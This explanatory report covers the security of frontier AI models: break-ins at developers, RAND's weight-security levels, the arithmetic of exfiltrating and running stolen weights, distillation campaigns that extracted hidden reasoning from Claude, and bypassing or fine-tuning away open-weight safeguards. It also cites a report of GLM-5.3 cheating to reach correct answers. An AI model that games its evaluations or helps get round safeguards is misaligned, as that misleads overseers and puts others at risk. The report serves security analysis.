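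Lindner also argued that the more organisations Anthropic admitted, the more likely the wrong person was to get the model. This must be true to some extent, and the June expansion roughly quadrupled the number of organisations. But the April break-in reportedly went through a contractor who evaluated models, and a shorter list of Glasswing partners would not have prevented it. Limiting each evaluator's login to the models they were testing would probably have helped more.

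A later case involved third-party software instead of a vendor's login. In October 2026, researchers at a company called Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through this software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that they reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it closed the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached its source code or model weights.

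## Theft of model weights

The attackers described so far used models that stayed on a developer's servers, so the developer could shut them out once it noticed them. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model on other hardware, where the developer could not cut off access. As of early December 2026, no theft of weights from a leading developer's own systems is publicly known. Assessments of the danger therefore rest mainly on what experts think attackers could do and on how well developers seem to guard their models.

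### RAND's framework

The usual terms for this subject come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and looked for real attacks on other computer systems to check that each method of theft was practical.

The study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover fairly ordinary hacking: running malicious code, taking over logins, defeating the system that checks logins, and getting around that system, for instance by finding a less guarded copy. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. Physical entry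 ranges from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building.

Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another. For example, the Discord group that used Mythos Preview relied on a contractor's permission and details from a supplier's data breach, and better protection against malicious code would not have stopped it from using either.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level to match each class.

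| Class of attacker | Rough upper limit for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | 1 |
| Lone professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | 2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with little money but real access | 3 |
| Leading state hacking groups, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | 4 |
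| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | 5 |

The same country can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND thinks the top countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but reserve their largest efforts for a handful of targets. Whether a developer needs level 4 or level 5 therefore depends partly on how badly a government wants its model.

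The researchers also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. They put the chance of success by tricking staff at 40–60% for an amateur and over 80% for a crime syndicate. For bribery, they put it at no more than 20% for amateurs and lone professionals, but 60–80% for a syndicate. These figures are rough averages of expert opinion. Success means only that the method brought the attacker closer to the weights, and a complete theft could take several such steps.

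Some methods of stealing model weights are realistic only for states, such as sending a spy to apply for a job or reading the faint signals that leak from hardware. RAND puts the number of these methods at eight in one place and about a dozen in another, while its table of scores implies nine.

RAND warned that some of its 2024 estimates could change substantially, and at least one probably has. It gave a crime syndicate only a 20–40% chance of using a ready supply of zero-days, against 60–80% for a standard state operation. Mythos Preview has since found thousands of zero-days, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting similar hacking ability in GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). If criminals can now find flaws in bulk, level 3 security may stop fewer criminals than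 in 2024. But developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first, so it isn't clear which side has gained more.

The upper levels are much harder to reach. For level 4, RAND asks for four independent layers of defence, encryption that protects the weights even while the model runs, occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors. Level 5 requires eight layers, supervised access for everyone, and storage of all copies not in production use on a network with no outside connection. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

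Some of the experts thought the level 3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

### How well developers guard their weights

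RAND offered the levels as a planning aid and said they were not meant to be a standard, but people now use them to rate companies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper attributed the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said the companies were "not even fully" at level 3.

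Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because outsiders can't see many of the controls that protect weights. But Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 describes a similar gap. According to Faisal, the company judged its protection inadequate for any model at or above the level of Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days as out of scope, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

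These exclusions fit the reported rating quite well. RAND puts insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, in the same class as crime syndicates, so a developer that doesn't claim to stop sophisticated insiders can hardly claim all of level 3. Anthropic also excludes well-equipped states, which rules out levels 4 and 5 for now, though it says it is investing heavily to reach them.

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, and Reuters could not verify the ratings itself. The ratings cover only these two companies, not Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

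Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, commit the companies to stronger safety measures, including security, as their models become more capable. Anthropic's August report suggests that the models have improved faster than their protection.

Earlier warnings were harsher but rested on less public detail. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from the leading laboratories and found very weak defences against espionage at some of them. A later report co-written by Edouard Harris, also of Gladstone, concluded that thieves could steal models from today's top data centres and probably from those under construction. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Harris warned that developers might be unable to refit dozens of sites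 to the necessary standard. Both warnings came from the same firm, so they don't independently confirm each other.

#### Why developers stop short

Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, gives two economic reasons why companies invest too little in security. A company bears only a fraction of the harm that theft or sabotage could cause. It also falls behind competitors that spend less on security (Nevo, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). Both reasons apply to other industries, but the second is especially strong when developers are racing to release models every few weeks.

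Security can also slow research directly, because researchers who need special permission for each experiment on a model will run fewer experiments. Rosen's proposed improvements include isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Rosen also wants the government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who contributed to RAND's 2024 study, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

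*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 proposal for making the top level practical, sets out a first version of requirements for AI data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority state operations. It starts from the premise that a usable standard must also preserve productivity. RAND followed its first study with a 2025 report on how the US government and developers could strengthen the industry's security.

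In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* also applied this approach to the know-how behind models. It identified 44 attack vectors and again proposed five levels. RAND points out that a developer can gather weights in a few guarded places, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A spy may learn a valuable training technique from a short conversation.

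### Moving and running a terabyte

Model weights are much harder to steal than a technique because the files are so large. Nevo and colleagues noted that frontier model weights reached terabytes, which makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. File size gives less protection when data can be transferred out of the facility quickly.

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 1 terabyte if each number is stored in 8 bits, or one byte. Copying that file would take about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. An intruder could finish overnight at the faster speed, but the slower one would give the security team more than a week to notice.

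The file's size depends on how many bits store each number. At 16 bits it would be 2 terabytes, while a version rounded to 4 bits would be half a terabyte and usually a little less capable. The limit also has to apply to the total traffic through all of the network's exits. If ten exits each allowed 1 megabyte a second, an attacker could copy out the terabyte in about 28 hours.

Size alone does not protect a file on a poorly monitored network. The group that broke into Mercor allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, four times the size of the model in this example.

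The experts RAND consulted heatedly debated limiting outbound data from systems with access to weights. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful.

Simple arithmetic helps explain the disagreement. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 1 megabyte a second is enough for roughly 250,000 tokens a second, far more than a small research team would read. But a public service that generated a trillion tokens a day would send out 4 terabytes of text daily, or as much data as the example model's weights contain every six hours. A developer could hardly set a tight limit on the data leaving the whole service, but it could set one for each machine that holds the weights, since each produces only a small share of the text.

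Even a tight limit on transfer speed mainly delays theft. At a tenth of a megabyte a second, the transfer would take nearly four months. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a patient state might accept the delay. An insider could avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a memory card, since one smaller than a postage stamp can hold a terabyte. This is one reason RAND's upper security levels include searches, guards and bans on personal devices as well as limits on connections.

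#### What the copy needs

To run the example model at full speed, a thief has to fit its weights, about 1,000 gigabytes, into the memory of specialised AI chips. A common kind of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so the thief would need two. Together they hold 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 for the text the model is processing and its intermediate results. The 16-bit version would need four servers.

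The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, which is how the weights fit together. Nevo and colleagues think a thief might work this out from the weights themselves. They add that the architecture is harder to protect anyway, because it is a small amount of information that many employees need. If the developer has encrypted the weights, the thief must also steal the key.

Two servers cost far less than training a frontier model. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models. A state could easily obtain the servers, and a criminal might rent them or run the model in a hijacked cloud account. But two servers run only one copy of the model, which might be enough for a small team of hackers. A government that wanted to run 100 copies in parallel would need 1,600 chips.

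### Leaks, stolen secrets and break-ins

Outsiders have obtained the weights of advanced models without breaking into the developer's systems. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days copies were circulating openly online. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, and blamed an employee of an early customer. According to Nevo and colleagues, at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time.

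In both cases the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company. The cases are good evidence that every additional holder is a risk, but they provide little evidence about whether hackers could steal weights that a developer keeps to itself.

Thieves have also taken secrets other than weights. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions two cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

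Ding's case is the more worrying one for anyone guarding weights, because he was an engineer with legitimate access and Google's outer defences did not stand in his way. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, although they disagreed about much else. Someone with similar access to weights would have had to move far more data, but would already have been inside most of the same defences.

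More recently, small teams have shown that they can get into leading developers' networks. Three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A few weeks later, the Cathedral researchers broke into Anthropic, which said they had not reached its weights. An intruder in a company's network still has to find the machines that hold the weights, get permission to read them and move a very large file out unnoticed. But both teams got into the networks without anything like a state's resources.

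#### What the lack of a known theft means

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by state-linked groups in 2025. This finding covers only the groups and attacks that Google could see. Google suggested that one reason for the lack of attacks is that spies used to have to break in to get a company's technology, whereas anyone with an ordinary account can now try to copy some of a hosted model's abilities by questioning it.

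The lack of any known theft is stronger evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights than that states have not. A criminal who had a frontier model's weights would probably try to sell them, publish them or demand a ransom, any of which would attract attention. A spy agency would have good reason to keep the theft secret. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the developer might not notice. National security experts told Nevo and colleagues that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

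This does not mean that a secret theft has probably happened, since a state must still overcome the defences and may have found easier ways to get what it wants. The record so far is consistent with either no thefts or a few very well hidden ones.

### What stolen weights are worth

A thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's supervision, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points out. No log of the thief's requests would exist outside the thief's machines. This privacy would be very useful to a spy agency that now has to spread its questions over dozens of false accounts.

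However, open-weight models offer the same privacy for free. The value of stolen weights therefore depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best one anyone can download. For hacking, that advantage can disappear quickly. Anthropic reported comparable abilities in GLM-5.3 less than six months after it announced Mythos Preview, so someone who stole Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement would not have kept the advantage for long.

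Six months could still be enough to do lasting damage. A state could use that time to find flaws in widely used software and keep them for years, as long as nobody else discovered them. A thief with continuing access to a developer's network could also take each new model as it appeared, so hidden access may be worth more than a copy of any one model's weights.

The Cipher Brief's article argues that unreleased models are the most valuable ones to steal. Developers use their strongest models internally before outsiders can, and some of these models help design the next generation. A rival state that stole one could speed up its own AI research. It could also use the stolen model to train smaller, cheaper ones, which would partly get around American limits on exports of advanced chips. Smaller models would also partly address the objection that a thief would lack the hardware to run many copies,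 though they would probably be less capable than the original.

A rival could learn only so much from stolen weights. They contain the result of training but not the method, so a thief who wanted to build a better model would still need the developer's know-how. The recent alarm about encryption is an example. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, Faisal reports. US authorities also said the threat was not immediate or widespread, according to ynet. A spy who wanted those discoveries would do better to steal the documents that describe them, which are tiny compared with a model. The weights would be more useful for making further discoveries of the same kind.

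Most criminals have much less to gain from stealing model weights. Open-weight models can already handle routine hacking, and stolen accounts provide access to better models for a few dollars. A syndicate that spent $1 million breaking into an AI developer would have to host a model that might be out of date within a year. It could not openly sell access without revealing the theft, and the developer could probably run the same model more cheaply.

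Even if few criminals could run a stolen model, others could still use it for extortion, because a developer might pay a great deal to keep its newest weights off the internet. Publishing the weights would also be worse for everyone else than a secret theft by one state, since every other attacker could then download the model.

A company may be able to compete with a frontier model without stealing its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of using distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

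## Copying a model through its answers

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic explains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The dispute is about companies that secretly train on the answers of someone else's model, against its terms of service.

The companies accused of this are commercial AI developers, not hackers. But some, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, publish their models' weights, so anyone who downloads a model can use any abilities the company copied into it.

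### How the copying works

The model being copied is called the teacher, and the model trained on its answers is called the student. The student is usually already a capable language model. The student's owner chooses questions that require the abilities the student should gain, for instance tens of thousands of programming tasks, then sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The owner then trains the student so that it becomes likely to give those answers.

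"Likely" has an exact meaning. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives a probability to every token it could write next. In training, the student reads the question and the first part of the teacher's answer, and a program looks up the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote next. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, combines these probabilities over the whole answer:

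loss = −Σ log p(next token | question, answer so far)

Here p is the student's probability, and the sum runs over every token in the teacher's answer. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.7 + 0.2 + 2.3, or about 3.2. Most of it comes from the third token, so training mainly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. If its probability rises to 0.6, the loss falls to about 1.4, and the chance that the student would write the whole answer on its own rises from 4% to 24%. Over millions of answers, these adjustments also change how the student handles questions that nobody asked the teacher.

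Classical distillation gives the student more information. A developer that owns the teacher can see the probability it gave to every possible token, and can train the student to match them all:

loss = −Σ Σ q(token) log p(token)

Here q is the teacher's probability, the inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the outer sum covers each position in the answer. If the teacher gave "blue" a probability of 70% and "grey" 20%, the student learns that "grey" would also have been reasonable. Someone who sees only that the teacher wrote "blue" would have to ask the same question many times and count the replies to estimate those probabilities. Hosted models usually return text with at most a few of the probabilities, so outsiders mostly have to use the first formula.

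Outsiders therefore want text that includes as much of the teacher's reasoning as possible. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A student trained on this can learn how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning for users, partly to make copied transcripts less useful. Copiers have looked for ways to get the full reasoning instead. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

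A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Claude graded answers against set criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes it more likely to give the kinds that score well.

### What the developers counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through illicit resellers.

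Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions and gave some of its reasons. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This is fairly detailed for a corporate disclosure, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs.

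Other American developers made similar accusations that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' answers. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is a small fraction of Anthropic's totals, but it covers only one attack, so it doesn't show which company copiers target more often.

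By September Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since its first disclosure. It published counts for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
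| Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The 151 million figure is for Alibaba alone. The five counts add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different periods that the total means little. DeepSeek's count, for example, was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

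Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer running several AI agents could produce as much, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. Anthropic looks instead for many accounts that send similar requests aimed at the same few abilities.

An earlier count for Alibaba overlaps with this one. In a letter dated 10 June, seen by Reuters, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by the company between 22 April and 5 June. Unless Anthropic later found traffic it had missed, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come after 5 June.

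The other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax, have no published count for this period, and the accusations against them are different. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax meant to collect the customers' conversations for training. The inference is reasonable because the service didn't sell MiniMax's own models, but a record of the training data would be stronger evidence.

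#### Customers who were using Claude without knowing it

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One of its users, probably connected with China's military, was analysing surveillance footage of one person. DeepSeek relayed requests from someone handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, including valid passwords for a government database.

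This makes some evidence about attacks harder to interpret. If an attacker used Moonshot's Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service, Claude may have written some of the answers. Anthropic could then have seen requests that the attacker thought were going to a Chinese company. Neither would happen if the attacker downloaded the weights and ran the model privately.

### The US government's accusation

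On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's second disclosure, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying abilities from American models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list includes all of these companies except StepFun, along with Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training, which they said left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk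 and sharing them among teams of developers.

It is unclear how far the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's account, because the agencies and the companies probably relied on some of the same evidence. Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities. The White House had also said in April that it would share intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the agencies must have used more than Anthropic's logs, since they also described campaigns against Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models.

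The agencies' boldest claim was that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. To support that claim, they would need to know how much of each model's ability came from copied answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

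#### The argument over Kimi K3

On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build its new model, Kimi K3. US officials said the company had copied models including Anthropic's Fable 5. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable was released on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

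Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from Fable to K3, since a developer can add new training data late in the process and MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day. It also doesn't address the charge that Moonshot had been copying older Claude models for months.

In September the agencies repeated the claim that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5, including it among 18 American models. But Anthropic, which owns Fable, said Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models. It said only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence, but the claim that Moonshot copied Fable is less well supported than the claim that it copied Opus.

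### Replies from China, and the law

None of the six companies responded when reporters asked about the advisory, The Next Web says. China's foreign ministry responded by telling the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears", Chan reports. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

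The ministry had already said in July that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (China's Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). It gave no examples. If American developers train on the answers of Chinese open-weight models, they may well have permission, since a developer that publishes its weights can allow this in the licence. Anthropic's terms, by contrast, forbid what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing.

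But breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. Several AI experts who objected to the charges against Moonshot noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, according to Shen. Export controls don't obviously apply either. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Fortune (2026). As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

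Opening accounts with stolen cards and using stolen API keys is fraud, whatever the model is then asked, and is the most clearly illegal part of the copying. But Anthropic mostly attributes those acts to the resellers, so a laboratory's liability would depend on what it knew about its supplier. MiniMax would be in a weaker position than most if it did own a reseller.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also have commercial reasons to complain. They compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, which would slow those competitors. CyberScoop also reports that authors and artists are suing American AI companies over the material they trained on. These are good reasons to have someone else examine the logs, but weaker reasons to think that Anthropic invented the campaigns, because in reporting them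 it also told its customers and investors that rivals could copy part of its product cheaply.

#### Exchanges are a poor measure of ability

The published counts measure traffic, including some exchanges that the student model did not learn from directly. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were ordinary customer requests, and Anthropic does not say how many of these Moonshot used for training. Exchanges also vary in length, from one short answer to a long programming session.

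In Anthropic's own experiments, distillation considerably improved a model's programming, reasoning and use of software tools with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. Anthropic did not publish the size of the improvement or say how capable the model was beforehand. Its starting capability matters because a weak model can improve much more by learning from Claude than one already close to the frontier.

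Copied answers also can't replace computing power. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all its computing access abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This estimate suggests that Moonshot is short of more than answers, although a company that got its models mainly by copying would also need chips to train them.

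### Whether safeguards survive copying

In February Anthropic thought that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By September it stated flatly that the safeguards "do not transfer". This is clearly true of filters, monitoring and account bans, since a student model cannot learn them from the original's answers.

Refusals are different because they are text, so a student trained on a teacher's refusals would learn to refuse similar requests. But the copier chooses which answers to keep, and a company that wants its model to program better has little reason to keep refusals. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios warned that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. "Strip" is a little misleading because the student never had Claude's safeguards, and its owner has to decide whether to build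 new ones.

Some of the accused companies restrict their models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, occasionally refused requests in AISI's tests. Anthropic also saw DeepSeek use Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways censors would accept, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. So a copied model may have restrictions, but they will reflect its new owner's priorities, which may not include preventing hacking.

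Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous tasks in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. This is plausible for hacking, because finding software flaws depends heavily on reading code carefully and reasoning about it, which are the skills the copiers wanted. But Anthropic has published no scores from these experiments, so its own statement is the only evidence for the finding.

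#### Zhipu's hacking exercises

Zhipu's case is the most relevant because the company tried to copy hacking ability directly. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges before releasing GLM-5.3. They first tried to get solutions from Fable, but its stricter cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to another American company's leading model, which Anthropic does not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

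Safeguards on the teacher can therefore limit what a student learns, even though the student doesn't inherit them. A model that won't solve a hacking challenge provides no solution to copy. This protection is only as strong as the safeguards on the least guarded model of similar ability, since a copier can use another model, as Zhipu did.

Anthropic found GLM-5.3 about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but it is not publicly known how much of that ability came from copying. The order of events is consistent with copying, and the exercises probably helped. But Zhipu also had its own researchers and training methods, and nobody has published a comparison between GLM-5.3 and a version trained without the copied answers. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so as far as anyone knows, Zhipu did not copy from either model.

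### From a copied model to an attack

Neither of Anthropic's accounts of distillation describes a break-in carried out with a distilled model, and The Next Web and CyberScoop mention none in their reports on the joint advisory. Anthropic's February warning described a possibility, saying that foreign laboratories "can" feed copied abilities into military and intelligence systems.

Copying is probably already connected to attacks in a loose sense, because attackers use Chinese open-weight models and, if the accusations are right, some of those models learned partly from Claude or GPT. To show that copying made an attack possible, though, an investigator would have to establish that the attacker used a particular version of a model, that the version had trained on copied answers, and that it would have failed without them. The investigator might be able to identify the version from logs on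 the attacker's machine, but would need the developer's training records to confirm what it trained on. Testing whether it would have failed would require retraining the model without the copied answers, which only its developer could realistically do.

Responsibility is just as hard to trace from a company to its government. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but The Next Web rightly notes that a government can be aware of a campaign without directing it. Alibaba and Moonshot have an obvious commercial reason to copy a better model, whether or not any official wants them to.

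Members of Congress have looked more closely at possible military ties. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen found that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The report includes an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force, the part of China's military responsible for cyber operations. Even a proven tie between the two would not show that the military had ordered the copying or used the resulting model in an attack. Chinese military hackers also wouldn't need a special arrangement to use GLM-5.3, because anyone can download it.

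## Open-weight models adapted for attack

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, expected GLM-5.3 to be useful to hackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai then released it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

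The controls were weak, so attackers who download GLM-5.3 may have very little to remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the security company Irregular found much the same. In Irregular's tests, the officially released model refused none of 13 attack scenarios, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

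### Why safeguards on a downloaded model don't last

The developer's filters and bans don't work on a model running on someone else's hardware, so refusal training is the only safeguard left. Refusal training changes which answers the model tends to give but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and further training can reverse the change. This takes far less computing than training the model did, because the model already has the abilities. Many attackers don't need to do this themselves, since other people publish "uncensored" versions of popular models.

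CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that users who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well the model resists such tricks.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that simulates tampering while a model is being trained, to make an unwanted ability hard to recover. The resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of further training. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that fairly small changes to an attack could defeat this defence and a similar one, so such defences may fail against attacks their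 designers did not anticipate.

A different approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such text, many more than earlier defences had withstood, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it in the prompt.

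This kind of data filtering would be hard to apply to hacking. A developer can leave out virology papers without making a model worse at programming, but finding a software flaw mostly takes the ability to read code closely, which is what customers want from a coding model. Removing descriptions of known attacks might still slow down a novice. AISI says that no current approach to open-weight models guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk, and that seems about right for hacking.

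### Criminal chatbots since WormGPT

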